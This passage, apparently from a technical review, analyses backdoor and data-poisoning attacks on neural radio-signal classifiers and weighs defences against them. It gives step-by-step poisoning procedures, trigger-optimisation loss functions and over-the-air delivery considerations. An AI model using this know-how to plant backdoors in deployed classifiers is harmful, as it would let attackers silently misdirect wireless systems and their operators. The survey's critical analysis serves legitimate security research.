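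Other modulations have different symmetries. BPSK looks the same only after a 180-degree rotation, so a 90-degree rotation does mark it. 8PSK looks the same after every 45 degrees, so a 45-degree rotation, which marks 16QAM most strongly, leaves no mark on 8PSK. A report of a rotation attack should therefore state the angle and the modulations that the attacker rotated.

### Random rotation as a defence

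The owner of a classifier can try to mask a fixed-rotation trigger by rotating signals by random angles. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu borrowed this idea from image recognition and applied it to the training signals, drawing the angles from a set range. Accuracy on clean signals at 10 dB fell from 80% to 52%. It fell to 37% when the receiver also rotated the test signals by random angles from the same range. They concluded that the defence was ineffective because it reduced accuracy too much.

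The paper gives no attack success rate for the defended classifier, so the experiment measures the drawbacks of the defence but does not show whether the backdoor survived. It also omits the range of angles, the number of poisoned examples and the number of classes.

The meaning of the results depends on the number of classes. If the task was still to tell 8PSK from 16QAM, guessing would score 50%. The defended classifier would then have learned almost nothing at 52%, and at 37% it would have done worse than guessing, since reversing every answer would have raised its accuracy to 63%.

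Rotation doesn't change each point's distance from the centre, so it should not do this much damage on its own. The 8PSK points all lie at one distance from the centre and the 16QAM points lie at three, so a network could separate the two modulations without using the phase.

The poisoned labels might explain the 52%. Random rotation can erase the difference between poisoned and clean 16QAM signals. If 480 of the 800 16QAM training examples, the highest number the paper mentions, were labeled 8PSK, the network would do best by classifying all 16QAM signals as 8PSK, which gives an accuracy of 50%. The poisoned labels can't explain the 37%, because a network that classifies every signal as 8PSK still gets all the 8PSK signals right.

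With all 11 modulations, guessing would score about 9%, and both results would be poor but plausible. The starting accuracy of 80% also fits this reading better, since the full set contains pairs that are hard to tell apart even at high SNR. Under either reading, it is odd that the classifier lost a further 15 points on test signals rotated over the same range as the training signals. These test signals closely resemble the training signals, so the classifier should have handled them about as well as unrotated ones.

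*Data Augmentation for Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classification* instead used rotation to improve accuracy on all 11 modulations of RML2016.10a. It added rotated copies to the training data, expanding the set from 110,000 to 440,000 examples. At test time it also rotated each signal, summed the network's predicted probabilities over the rotated versions and chose the modulation with the highest total. Accuracy rose by about 8% between −6 and −2 dB and by about 2% from 4 dB upwards. Rotation helped more than mirroring the constellation or adding noise.

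The two results are compatible because the augmentation study rotated its signals only by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. These rotations map the 16QAM constellation onto itself, so they give the network more examples of a familiar constellation, whereas random angles produce orientations it has never seen. Rotating by these four angles also doesn't protect against the backdoor, because a 16QAM signal with a 10-degree trigger is still 10 degrees out of place after another quarter turn.

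*Enhancing Automatic Modulation Recognition With a Reconstruction-Driven Vision Transformer Under Limited Labels* (2025) describes the same four angles and cites earlier studies for the gains, which were largest when training data were scarce. It therefore adds no evidence about random angles.

A fair test of the defence would rotate the phase of each training recording by a single random angle from the full circle, then report the accuracy for each class and the attack success rate. In theory the trigger should stop working, since poisoned and clean 16QAM signals would have the same statistics during training. The false labels would remain, but with 100 poisoned examples they would affect one in eight of the 16QAM recordings at a given SNR, which a network can usually tolerate.

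The owner could also remove the absolute phase from the input, for example by multiplying each sample by the complex conjugate of the sample before it. A constant rotation cancels, because e^(jθ)·e^(−jθ) = 1, while the changes in phase from sample to sample remain. The multiplication also combines the noise of two samples, so accuracy would probably suffer at low SNR. This defence protects only against a trigger that rotates the whole recording by one angle. If an attacker rotated only part of the signal, the processed input would still contain a phase jump where the rotation begins.

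## Triggers optimised to look ordinary, with changed and unchanged labels

The phase-rotation attack leaves false labels in the training data. A cumulant test can expose them because, as Huang and colleagues point out, rotating a signal does not change its fourth-order cumulants.

Two attacks from 2023 are harder to find. Huang and colleagues leave every label unchanged and alter the poisoned recordings only very slightly. Zhao, Tang and colleagues, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification*, change the labels but train the trigger together with the network, so that the trigger can be much weaker than the signal. (A different group, whose first author is also called Zhao, carried out the attack on cloud-stored recordings.)

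### A BPSK recording with the features of 8PSK

In Huang and colleagues' main example, the attacker wants a receiver to classify 8PSK signals as BPSK when a trigger is present. Their method, adapted from a 2020 attack on image classifiers, works on a recording's features, which are the numbers a network computes from the recording before assigning it a label. Two recordings can look almost the same but have very different features.

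The attacker prepares each poisoned example in four steps:

1. Draw 40 random values as the trigger and place them at a random position in a sequence of 128 samples that is otherwise zero. Call this sequence t.
2. Add t to an 8PSK recording, y_s.
3. Take a BPSK recording, y_b, and search for a small disturbance p that gives y_b + p nearly the same features as y_s + t.
4. Add y_b + p to the public dataset with its true label, BPSK.

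The third step is an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖f(y_s + t) − f(y_b + p)‖² over p, subject to |p_i| ≤ δ for every i.

Here f(y) is the list of features for the recording y, and the expression to minimise is the sum of squared differences between two such lists. δ limits how much the attacker may change any single value in the BPSK recording.

The attacker solves the problem by projected gradient descent. Each step moves p slightly to bring the two sets of features closer together, then replaces any value outside the range [−δ, δ] with the nearest limit. Huang and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 and allowed 5,000 steps.

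A simplified case with two features shows why this plants a backdoor. Suppose clean BPSK recordings have features near (0, 0), clean 8PSK recordings near (10, 0), and 8PSK recordings with the trigger near (10, 6). The poisoned recordings are BPSK with a tiny disturbance, but their features are also near (10, 6). Because they carry the label BPSK, training moves the boundary between the two labels until (10, 6) is on the BPSK side. A straight line can still separate (0, 0) and (10, 6) from the clean 8PSK recordings at (10, 0), so clean accuracy need not fall. The trained network then labels an 8PSK signal with the trigger as BPSK, because its features are near (10, 6).

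The trigger never appears in the training data, so an inspector who searches the dataset for a recurring burst of noise will find nothing. The labels also agree with the constellation diagrams. Huang and colleagues argue that a cumulant test would classify the poisoned recordings as BPSK too, although they do not report running one. They found that the poisoned recordings form a separate cluster in the network's activations, which an inspector could use to look for them.

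A bound of 0.0001 may or may not be small, depending on the scale of the recordings, which the paper does not discuss. If a 128-sample recording has a total energy of 1, a typical sample has a magnitude of 1/√128, about 0.088. Changing both I and Q by 0.0001 moves that sample by about 0.16% of its magnitude. The noise in an 18 dB recording is about 12.6% of the signal's amplitude, roughly 80 times larger than the disturbance. Even if the samples were ten times smaller, the noise would be about eight times larger than the disturbance.

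A disturbance this weak suits an attacker who can write to the dataset file, because the disturbance stays intact there. An attacker who transmitted the poisoned signals for someone else to record would probably fail, because the receiver would add noise much stronger than p.

### What the near-100% success rate depends on

For each SNR, Huang and colleagues built a training set of 500 recordings: 100 poisoned BPSK, 150 clean BPSK and 250 clean 8PSK. They fine-tuned a network to choose between the two modulations and tested it on 200 8PSK recordings with the trigger. The network misclassified almost 100% of these at every SNR. The success rate rose with the length of the trigger, so they chose a length of 40 samples. The network rarely misclassified clean recordings above about −5 dB.

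The attacker poisoned 40% of the BPSK class, which was 20% of the whole training set. The complete RML2016.10a dataset has 1,000 BPSK recordings at each SNR. To reach the same share of the class by adding poisoned recordings, an attacker would need about 667 at each SNR, or more than 13,000 in total. Adding only 100 at each SNR would poison about 9% of the class, and the reported rate does not show whether that would be enough.

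The attacker also used the features of a pre-trained VT-CNN2, and the victim's classifier was a fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning usually changes a network's features less than training from scratch does, so the poisoned BPSK recordings were more likely to stay near the triggered 8PSK ones in the victim's features. A receiver's owner who downloads a public dataset may well train a new network from scratch, and its features might not place the two near each other. The paper reports no test of this case or of a different network design, though its open-dataset scenario requires the attack to work on whatever network the owner chooses.

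The success rate hardly varied with SNR because Huang and colleagues assumed that the channel does not affect the trigger, and added the same kind of trigger to recordings at every SNR. Each recording in RML2016.10a is scaled to the same energy after the noise is added, so the legitimate signal accounts for only about 1% of a recording's energy at −20 dB, compared with 98% at 18 dB. Relative to the legitimate signal, a trigger of fixed size is therefore about 100 times as powerful at −20 dB as at 18 dB, and a real attacker would have to supply that extra power.

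The paper does not state the trigger's power. It describes the random values as uniformly distributed in one place and normally distributed in another, without giving a range or variance. If the trigger's samples are as strong as the signal's, 40 of them add 31% to the energy of a 128-sample recording, so the trigger is only 5 dB below the signal. At a tenth of that amplitude, it would be 25 dB below. A strong burst of noise might make even a network trained on clean data confuse 8PSK with BPSK, and the paper does not report how such a network classified the triggered recordings.

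### Training the trigger and the network together

Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker controls training and later has malware on the receiver, so the attacker does not have to choose a trigger in advance. Training adjusts the trigger's values along with the network's weights, so the trigger adapts to the network as the network learns to recognise it.

The attacker first chooses which samples to alter, at most 10% of each recording. The trigger starts as random noise with the same variance as the clean signals, calculated separately for I and Q. Three quantities then guide the training:

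- The **clean loss** is high when the network gives the wrong label to an untriggered recording. Minimising it preserves clean accuracy.
- The **poison loss** is high when the network gives a triggered recording any label other than the target.
- The **difference penalty** is the mean squared difference between a recording with the trigger and the same recording without it. Minimising it makes the trigger weaker.

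The three terms are L_C = L(F(x), y), L_P = L(F(x + δ), y_target) and L_M = the mean of (x + δ − x)² after scaling, where F is the network, x is a recording, y is its label and δ is the trigger. Here δ is the trigger itself, whereas in the clean-label attack it was the bound on the disturbance. L is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability.

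The attacker trains the network's weights to minimise L_C + αL_P + βL_M over the training data, and the trigger to minimise αL_P + βL_M. In the conference paper, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. L_M does not depend on the network's weights, so it affects the network only by changing the trigger that the network has to learn. Before calculating the penalty, the attacker scales the recordings to a common range, because the I/Q values run from about −3 to 3 in the modulation data but from −0.08 to 0.08 in the fingerprinting data.

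Each round of training updates the trigger and then the network. With the poison loss alone, the trigger could grow until the network always detected it. The penalty limits this growth, so training produces a trigger that is weak but still effective.

Zhao and colleagues tried placing the altered samples in one continuous block at the start of the recording, at fixed intervals, and at random positions. They expected the block to be the easiest to notice and the random positions the hardest. The positions are an input to the training algorithm, so the attacker appears to pick the random ones once and reuse them for every signal.

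They tested the attack on the 24 modulations of the 2018 RadioML data and on ORACLE's 16 radios. They poisoned 10% of the training recordings, altering 10% of the samples in each, and repeated the training with each label in turn as the target. On the modulation data, the success rate was 100% for all three placements, and clean accuracy was 92.1% to 92.5%, compared with 92.5% for an unpoisoned network. On the 16 radios, the success rate was 99.3% to 99.6%, and clean accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the unpoisoned network's 98.2%.

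The trigger's placement made little difference to the attack's success. In the longer journal version, Tang and colleagues suggest this is because convolutional networks are poor at capturing how a signal changes over time. Triggers that started from noise with a fifth of the usual variance performed about as well.

### How weak the trained trigger is

Zhao and colleagues measure the trigger's size by the normalised mean squared error,

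NMSE = Σ|x − x′|² / Σ|x − x̄|²,

where x is the clean recording, x′ is the recording with the trigger and x̄ is the average of the clean samples. For a signal whose average is close to zero, this is roughly the trigger's energy divided by the signal's. On the modulation data, the penalty reduced it from 0.8 or 0.9 to about 0.012, while the success rate stayed above 99%. On the radios, it fell from between 1.6 and 1.8 to between 0.001 and 0.0024.

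They count any trigger with an error below 1 as stealthy, which is far too generous. An error of 1 means that the trigger has as much energy as the signal. Because the trigger is confined to 10% of the samples, one with an error of 0.9 over the whole recording would still count as stealthy even though it has about nine times as much power as the signal in the samples it alters.

Over the whole recording, the trained trigger has 0.012 times the signal's power, which is about 19 dB below the signal. Within the altered samples, it has about 12% of the signal's power, or 9 dB below. Whether an inspector could notice it there depends on the noise. The modulation recordings have an SNR of 30 dB, so the noise has only 0.1% of the signal's power, and the trigger is about 120 times as powerful as the noise in the altered samples.

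At an SNR of 10 dB, the noise would have 10% of the signal's power and would be about as strong as the trigger in those samples. This would help hide the trigger but also make it harder for the network to recognise, and the experiment does not show which effect would matter more. An attacker could retrain on noisier signals and accept a stronger trigger, but the published error of 0.012 would no longer apply. The fingerprinting signals were also recorded in favourable conditions, with every transmitter 2 feet from the receiver.

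A trigger can keep every sample within the normal range and still create an unusual sequence. Real signals are limited in bandwidth, so neighbouring samples tend to be similar when a receiver samples quickly. A trigger that changes isolated samples can break this pattern. An outlier filter that checks samples one at a time would miss the change, but a filter that compares neighbouring samples might catch it.

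The attack also needed fewer poisoned recordings than the main experiment used. Success was high and stable once the attacker had poisoned 4% of the training set and altered at least 6% of the samples in each recording (about 60 of 1,024 for the modulation data and 8 of 128 for the radios). Tang and colleagues tested smaller poisoned shares and found high success from 1.4%.

These percentages are shares of the whole training set. The modulation training set has about 78,600 recordings, roughly 3,280 for each modulation. Poisoning 4% means altering about 3,150 recordings and labelling them all as the target modulation. If the attacker draws them evenly from the 24 modulations, about half of the recordings with the target label are poisoned, compared with about a quarter at 1.4%. A customer who outsources the training may never see the altered set, but an attacker planting the same trigger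 in a shared dataset would leave a conspicuously large class.

Both versions of the paper report that the backdoor passed two standard tests, Neural Cleanse and STRIP.

### The same trigger without changed labels

Tang and colleagues add a version in which the labels stay the same. The attacker replaces the poison loss with

L_P = 1 / L(F(x + δ), y),

where y is now the recording's true label. This quantity is small when the network is badly wrong about the triggered recording, so training pushes the network away from the true label.

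The formula does not contain the target label and rewards any wrong answer equally, yet Tang and colleagues report that nearly all triggered signals receive the label the attacker chose. They write that the training can establish the link to the target label, but they do not explain which step selects it. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to supply that step. If the training program uses the target label in its calculations, the attack changes the labels in practice, even though the stored dataset still contains the true ones.

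When poisoned recordings keep their true labels, the network can ignore the trigger and learn from the ordinary features of the signal, since a triggered BPSK signal still has all the ordinary features of BPSK. The attacker therefore adds a second disturbance to these recordings before inserting the trigger. The attacker trains this disturbance until the network gives every label about the same probability, which leaves the trigger as the most useful feature.

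The paper limits this second disturbance to one thousandth of the signal's typical amplitude, which is 60 dB below the signal and 30 dB below the noise in the modulation data. Surprisingly, adding such a small disturbance reduced the trigger's normalised error from about 2.0 to 0.7 in the paper's comparison for modulation classification. The difference penalty alone reduced the error to about 0.3, and the two together reduced it to 0.091 or less.

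The table gives the range of results over the three placements.

| Labels | Task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy (unpoisoned network) | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 24 modulations | 100% | 92.1–92.5% (92.5%) | 0.011–0.012 |
| Changed | 16 radios | 99.3–99.6% | 97.7–98.6% (98.2%) | 0.0011–0.0024 |
| Unchanged | 24 modulations | 99.5–100% | 92.6–93.5% (92.5%) | 0.084–0.091 |
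| Unchanged | 16 radios | 99.8–100% | 97.7–98.3% (98.2%) | 0.062–0.069 |

(For the changed labels on the radios, the journal's results table prints one error as 0.011, but the conference paper and the journal's own chart both give 0.0011.)

Leaving the labels unchanged barely affected the success rate but required a much stronger trigger, with about eight times the energy on the modulation data and roughly 30 to 55 times the energy on the radios. With 10% of the samples altered, an error of 0.091 means that the trigger is almost as powerful as the signal in those samples. As Tang and colleagues point out, leaving the labels unchanged makes the attack harder to detect during training but easier to detect in use.

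On the modulation data, clean accuracy was slightly higher with the unchanged-label attack than without any attack. The paper attributes this to the trigger and the second disturbance acting like the random noise that developers often add to training data to make a network more robust. A customer who compared only clean accuracy might therefore prefer the backdoored model. The unchanged-label attack was tested less thoroughly, on three randomly chosen target labels instead of all of them.

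### Triggers that move or change with the signal

The jointly trained trigger adds the same values at the same positions in every signal. This makes it easy to use but also gives a defender a fixed pattern to look for. Averaging many recordings that contain the trigger tends to cancel out their random data and leave the trigger.

Moving the trigger is a simple way to prevent this. Salmi and Bogucka mention an attack by Li and colleagues (2023) that places a noise trigger at random locations in the signal. A convolutional network can learn such a trigger because it applies the same filters along the whole recording. The clean-label attack also places its trigger at random locations.

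Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Wavelet Domain Frequency Steganography Backdoor Attack for Misleading Automatic Modulation Classification*, hide the trigger in the signal's frequency components instead of adding it to selected samples. They use the discrete wavelet transform, which separates slow changes in a signal from rapid ones. In its simplest form, the transform replaces two neighbouring samples a and b with (a + b)/√2, which measures their common level, and (a − b)/√2, which measures their difference. Increasing the second number by 0.1 and reversing the transform raises a by about 0.07 and lowers b by the same amount, so their sum does not change.

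The attack combines this transform with singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into simple patterns ordered by strength. Zhang and colleagues embed the trigger in the resulting components, and its exact form depends on the signal that carries it. They report that the trigger is more effective and less noticeable than earlier ones and evades several defences. Salmi and Bogucka class the attack as clean-label.

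*AT-GAN* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to generate the triggers. The method borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and a second evaluates them. Xu and colleagues train three networks together. A generator makes a new trigger for each signal, a discriminator keeps the trigger small, and the modulation classifier learns to give the triggered signal the target label. Zhao and colleagues also use joint training, but their method produces a single trigger that works for all signals. On two benchmark datasets, Xu and colleagues report better attack performance and a lower detection rate than with the earlier backdoors they used for comparison.

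A trigger that depends on the signal is harder to find by averaging but also harder to deliver. An attacker who disguises their own transmission can calculate the trigger before sending it, and malware inside the receiver can calculate it from the recording. Adding such a trigger to someone else's transmission would require knowing that signal in advance, as rotating the signal would. These designs therefore suit impersonation better than disruption from a distance.

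*Input Agnostic Trojan Attack for Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classification* (Vavilapalli, Baishya and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, uses a trigger that does not depend on the input. An attacker can prepare it once and send it without knowing what the other party is transmitting. But the trigger must work whatever data the signal carries, and a defender again has a single pattern to look for.

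In more recent work, attackers study the classifier to choose the trigger's position and shape. In their explanation-guided attack, Salmi and Bogucka put the trigger in the part of the signal that most affects the classifier's output. They build its values from a class prototype (a representation of a typical signal of that class) and from principal components (the directions in which the signals vary most). The attacker can therefore shape the trigger without training it jointly with the victim's network.

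The signals in that attack use OFDM, which sends data on many narrow frequencies at once in blocks called symbols. The attacker adds a trigger t[n] to each sample s[n] only in the selected part of a chosen symbol. The altered symbols then pass through the same transmission and reception as the clean ones, so the classifier trains on triggers that the simulated channel has distorted. Salmi and Bogucka define the poisoning ratio as the share of altered symbols within one training example, so a ratio of 10% in their paper is not comparable with the 10% of whole recordings that Zhao and colleagues poisoned.

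## Triggers made in the transmitter or sent over the air

Tang and colleagues report success rates above 99% for a trigger that malware writes directly into the recorded samples. A trigger sent by radio reaches the receiver late, rotated in phase, weakened and mixed with its own echoes. These effects damage the trigger most when the attacker adds it to someone else's signal, because the two transmissions then depend on different clocks and oscillators and travel different paths.

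### What the channel does to an added waveform

Echoes, delays and frequency differences turn the received sum of a legitimate signal s and an added trigger t into

y[n] = Σ h[l]·s[n−l] + e^(j2πνn)·Σ g[l]·t[n−d−l] + w[n].

Here n is the sample index and w is the noise. Each sum runs over the echoes, and h[l] and g[l] are the two transmitters' gains for the path that arrives l samples late. d is the trigger's timing error in samples, and ν is the difference between the two transmitters' frequencies in cycles per sample.

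**Timing.** If a trigger consists of independent random values, delaying it by one sample pairs each value with an unrelated one, and the correlation with the original typically falls to about 0.1 for a 100-sample trigger. A small delay matters less if the trigger changes slowly. The distance the signal travels adds little timing error at low sampling rates. A radio wave travels 1.5 km in one sample at 200,000 samples per second, but only 15 m at 20 million. The attacker usually does not know when the receiver starts each recording, which is a bigger problem than distance. A convolutional network's filters respond to a pattern wherever it occurs, but the fully connected layers after them usually give each position its own weights. The network therefore recognises delayed triggers reliably only if its training data included them.

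**Phase alignment.** An added waveform can be detected even when the phase of g is unknown, unlike a rotation, which an unknown carrier phase hides. A detector can multiply each received sample by the complex conjugate of the matching trigger sample, add up the products and take the magnitude of the sum. The unknown phase rotates the trigger's part of the sum without changing its size. For a 100-sample trigger with a tenth of the signal's power, that part has about 10 times the power of the signal's part, so the trigger stands out. A network can learn something similar from examples that contain the trigger at many phases, but a network trained on only one phase may not recognise the others.

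The phase can also change during the recording. Two oscillators that differ by one part per million are 900 Hz apart at a carrier frequency of 900 MHz. Over 128 samples at 200,000 samples per second, the trigger's phase shifts by about 207 degrees relative to the signal's, which roughly halves the trigger's contribution to the detector's sum. At 20 million samples per second, the shift is only 2 degrees, which barely changes the sum.

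**Fading.** Echoes change the trigger's shape. A trigger of (1, −1, 1) with an echo of half the amplitude one sample later arrives as (1, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The trigger's received strength also varies. In the Rayleigh model, which describes a channel with many reflections and no direct path, the received power is below a tenth of its average about 10% of the time. A trigger that is only just strong enough at average power will therefore often fail.

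Most receivers process a signal in ways that suit the legitimate sender. Filters remove any part of the trigger outside the signal's band. An equaliser estimates the legitimate sender's channel and reverses it. If the signal s and the trigger t each arrive by a single path, with channel gains h and g, the equaliser turns h·s + g·t into s + (g/h)·t. This corrects the signal but multiplies the trigger by another unknown factor, 1/h. Scaling each recording to the same energy matters less, because a trigger with a tenth of the signal's power reduces the recording's amplitude by only about 5%.

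An attacker who controls the transmitter avoids most of these problems, because the trigger then has the same clock, oscillator and path as the signal, and an equaliser corrects both together. A successful test with a trigger made inside the transmitter is therefore weak evidence that an attacker who has to transmit from somewhere else would succeed.

### Amplifier clipping as a trigger

Salmi and Bogucka presented their power-amplifier attack at a conference in 2025 and released the paper in March 2026. The attack exploits a known weakness of OFDM. When several of the narrow frequencies peak together, the signal's total amplitude rises far above its usual level, and an amplifier cannot reproduce peaks above some limit A. In the paper's model, the amplifier reduces the amplitude of any sample above A to A without changing its phase, and leaves all other samples unchanged.

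To poison the training data, the attacker:

1. chooses some of the OFDM symbols before they reach the amplifier;
2. finds the samples whose amplitude is less than A by no more than 10% of A;
3. raises those samples to just above A, so that the amplifier clips them;
4. changes the labels of those samples to the target modulation.

The trigger is the difference between the amplifier's output with and without this change. (The printed formula adds a real number to each complex sample. That raises the amplitude by the intended amount only if the sample lies on the positive I axis, so the attacker presumably has to add the value in the direction of the sample's own phase.)

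The trigger's power is about 34 dB below the signal's, as estimated from the paper's settings. The limit A is 3 dB above the signal's typical amplitude, or about 1.4 times as high. The samples of an OFDM signal with 128 carriers behave much like random noise, so the amplifier clips about 14% of them without any attack, and another 6% lie within the 10% band below the limit. The attacker raises that 6%, each by at most 0.1A. This is about 10 of the 160 samples in each symbol, which include a 32-sample prefix that protects against echoes.

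Almost all of this trigger comes from the attacker's adjustment of the signal, and very little comes from the amplifier. When the attacker raises a sample from 0.95A to just above A, the amplifier clips it to A, which removes only the small excess. A real amplifier starts to compress a signal gradually below its limit, which might give the trigger a more distinctive shape, but this model leaves that out.

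When the classifier is in use, the attacker wants to disrupt other people's signals but cannot change the samples inside their transmitters. In Salmi and Bogucka's method, the attacker probes the amplifier, trains a second network to imitate it, and runs symbols through that network with and without the raised samples. The attacker then transmits the difference between the two outputs while the legitimate signal is on the air.

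This trigger differs from the one in the training data. During training, each small increase is applied to a sample already near the limit, in that sample's direction. The transmitted difference comes from a different symbol, so its increases fall on unrelated samples and point in unrelated directions. Each test signal also gets its own randomly chosen stored difference, so the network has no fixed pattern to recognise. The paper does not explain why a network trained on the first kind of change should respond to the second.

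Salmi and Bogucka tested their amplifier attack in simulation on VT-CNN2, trained on 10,000 symbols from 11 modulations. At an SNR of 8 dB, poisoning 5% of the symbols gave a success rate of about 95%. The phase-rotation attack required poisoning 12% to reach that rate, and the input-agnostic attack by Vavilapalli and colleagues required 15%. With 5% poisoned, the amplifier attack's success rate stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 dB, whereas at low SNR the phase-rotation attack fell below 80% and the input-agnostic attack below 70%. Clean accuracy stayed within about 2% of the unpoisoned network's.

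Even at an SNR of 8 dB, the noise has roughly 400 times the power of a trigger 34 dB below the signal, which makes these success rates hard to explain, especially those at low SNR. The attacker could transmit a stronger trigger than the one in the training signals, but the paper does not mention this. It also does not explain how the network's labels for individual samples are combined into one label for the signal, which affects what the success rate measures.

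All of these results come from simulation. The training signals passed through a simulated fading channel with a phase offset, and the receiver then applied clipping-noise cancellation, which estimates the distortion from clipping and subtracts it. Such methods usually require the modulation to reconstruct the undistorted signal, so it is unclear how a receiver could run one before its classifier has identified the modulation.

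The test trigger faced easier conditions because the experiment added it directly to the received test signals, with no delay, echoes or channel gain of its own. Salmi and Bogucka rely here on Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's result for fading, which covers only a phase rotation. A phase rotation has the same effect before or after a channel that combines delayed and weakened copies of a signal, because every copy turns by the same angle. But the echoes of a transmitted waveform overlap and change its shape, as in the three-sample example.

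The attack also requires changing labels, which an attacker cannot do just by controlling the amplifier. Under the rule as printed, the attacker relabels every sample above 0.9A in a poisoned symbol, including those the amplifier would have clipped anyway. These samples make up about 20% of the poisoned symbols, and 5% of all symbols are poisoned, so the attacker relabels about 1% of all samples.

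### Choosing the trigger's position with SHAP

Salmi and Bogucka's explanation-guided attack positions the trigger using SHAP, a method that scores each part of an input by its effect on the output.

The simulated OFDM symbols have 640 samples, which the attacker divides into 20 windows of 32 samples or 10 windows of 64. To score a window, the attacker replaces a random selection of the other windows with pieces of other signals and runs the classifier twice, once with the window intact and once with it replaced too. If the classifier gives the target label a probability of 0.30 with the window intact and 0.22 with it replaced, the difference of 0.08 is one measurement of the window's effect. The attacker repeats this for 100 random selections, averages the results over 200 symbols from each class, and puts the trigger in the window with the highest score.

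An arbitrary phase could distort these scores, so the attacker first rotates each window until the average of its samples lies on the positive I axis. The scores then depend on amplitudes and on phase changes within the window. The attacker reverses the rotation before transmission.

The trigger's values come from the formula

t = α·(λμ + (1−λ)p) / ‖λμ + (1−λ)p‖.

Here μ is the class prototype (the median of the target class's windows), p is the first principal component of those windows, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the two. Dividing by the length ‖·‖ scales the mixture to length 1, so α sets the trigger's strength. Salmi and Bogucka tried values of α from 24 to 15 dB below the window's typical amplitude, but they do not say which value produced the reported results. Because α is the length of the whole trigger, the trigger's energy is spread over the window. In a 32-sample window,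 its power per sample would be 30 to 39 dB below the signal's.

This simulation tests the channel more thoroughly than the amplifier study does. The attacker inserts the trigger before transmission in both training and testing, so it passes through the amplifier and the channel. The amplifier compresses gradually instead of clipping abruptly. The channel has three paths with delays of 0, 2 and 4 samples, and each symbol gets a random phase between 0 and 360 degrees. Random phases would defeat a trigger that only rotates the signal, but a waveform inserted in the signal rotates with it, so the relation between the two stays the same. Because the trigger and the signal travel together, the results apply to a compromised transmitter but not to a trigger that arrives by a separate path. Salmi and Bogucka did not use radio hardware in this study either.

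They compared the attack with Li and colleagues' noise trigger at random locations and with the input-agnostic trigger. The table gives the success rates against a convolutional network.

| SNR | SHAP-guided trigger | Random-location trigger | Input-agnostic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 68.7% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| −4 dB | 70.6% | 39.3% | 46.9% |
| 8 dB | 79.4% | 65.1% | 78.2% |
| 16 dB | 80.3% | 73.6% | 80.5% |

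The SHAP-guided trigger succeeds much more often than the input-agnostic trigger in strong noise, but its success rate there is also the hardest to believe. At 8 dB its lead is only 1.2 points, and at 16 dB it is slightly behind. Choosing the trigger's position therefore helps little on a good link, where the attack still fails about one time in five. Whether that failure rate is acceptable may depend on whether the attacker can keep trying, as an impostor might, or needs one particular transmission to get through.

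The comparison is meant to give all three attacks the same poisoning ratio of about 4%, measured as a share of the samples within a symbol. Salmi and Bogucka calculate this ratio by dividing a window size of 20 by 512. But 20 is the number of windows in one of their settings. Each window has 32 or 64 samples, which is 5% or 10% of a 640-sample symbol. They do not report how many symbols or training examples were poisoned, so these rates cannot be compared with the rate in the amplifier attack, which is 5% of whole symbols.

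Salmi and Bogucka also tested whether the attack transfers from the convolutional network to a fully connected network and a recurrent network, which processes a signal sample by sample and carries information forward. The attack had similar success rates on all three. At the lowest SNR, the rates on the other two were slightly below the convolutional network's 69%, and above 10 dB they were slightly higher. This suggests that an attacker does not need to know which type of network the victim will train. The evidence is weaker because the paper does not name the network that supplied the SHAP scores, and only the results on the other two test transfer.

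### A waveform sent to a shared receiver

The best measurements of how timing errors affect a trigger come from a different task. In *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which two transmitters send pictures to one receiver at the same time. Each transmitter uses a neural network to turn a picture into 100 complex numbers, which it sends as I/Q samples. The receiver records the sum of the two signals. It has a separate pair of networks for each transmitter, one to reconstruct the picture and one to assign it to one of ten classes, such as ships or frogs.

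The attacker's trigger is a waveform of 100 random complex values, fixed throughout training and testing. A chosen share of the training updates use recordings that contain the waveform. These updates train the receiver to give the second transmitter's picture the target label, while the first transmitter's labels remain correct. After training, the attacker sends the waveform again to change how the receiver labels the second transmitter's pictures.

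Sagduyu and colleagues found high success rates at an SNR of 20 dB over a broad range of trigger strengths and poisoning ratios, with lower rates for weaker triggers and less poisoning. The receiver gave the first transmitter's pictures the target label only about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. Accuracy on clean signals fell by 0.07% on average across all settings and both transmitters. The reconstructed pictures stayed almost as good as before, so a user looking at them would have no reason to suspect the labels were wrong.

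These results assume that the trigger arrives exactly in step with the legitimate signals. When Sagduyu and colleagues delayed the trigger, the attack still worked if the delay was the same in training and testing, but success dropped almost to the level of guessing if the delays differed. One would expect this drop because the trigger consists of independent random values and the receiver's labelling networks are fully connected, with no filters that could find the same pattern at a new position. The attack might tolerate different delays better against a convolutional modulation classifier, but the experiment did not include one.

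Varying the delay during training restored most of the attack's success. With a trigger 10 dB weaker than the signal and a 10% poisoning ratio, training over a range of 5 delays kept 94.60% of the success rate of a perfectly timed trigger, and a range of 10 delays kept 91.52%. If the perfectly timed trigger succeeded 90% of the time, for example, the resulting success rates would be about 85% and 82%. The ranges cover only a small part of a 100-sample transmission, so the attacker still has to know roughly when the transmission starts.

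Sagduyu and colleagues ran the whole experiment in simulation, without any radio equipment. They gave the trigger its own random channel gain, separate from those of the two transmitters, so the simulation includes the unknown phase and strength that the amplifier study leaves out. Each link's gain is a single number, which excludes echoes, and the simulation has no frequency difference between the attacker and the legitimate transmitters.

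The paper describes the trigger as something the attacker transmits during training, but transmitting it is not enough to plant this backdoor. The training program also has to replace the second transmitter's labels whenever the trigger is present and leave the first transmitter's labels unchanged. An outsider with a radio could get the trigger into the recordings, but would still need control of the labels or the training program.

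### Tests on physical hardware

A trigger that reflects an existing signal avoids the timing problem. *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) used small aluminium plates to attack a radar that recognises hand movements. The radar sends millimetre waves at 76 to 81 GHz and compares their reflections with the signal it sent. A plate on the attacker's body reflects the radar's own signal, so the attacker needs no transmitter and has no clock or oscillator to synchronise.

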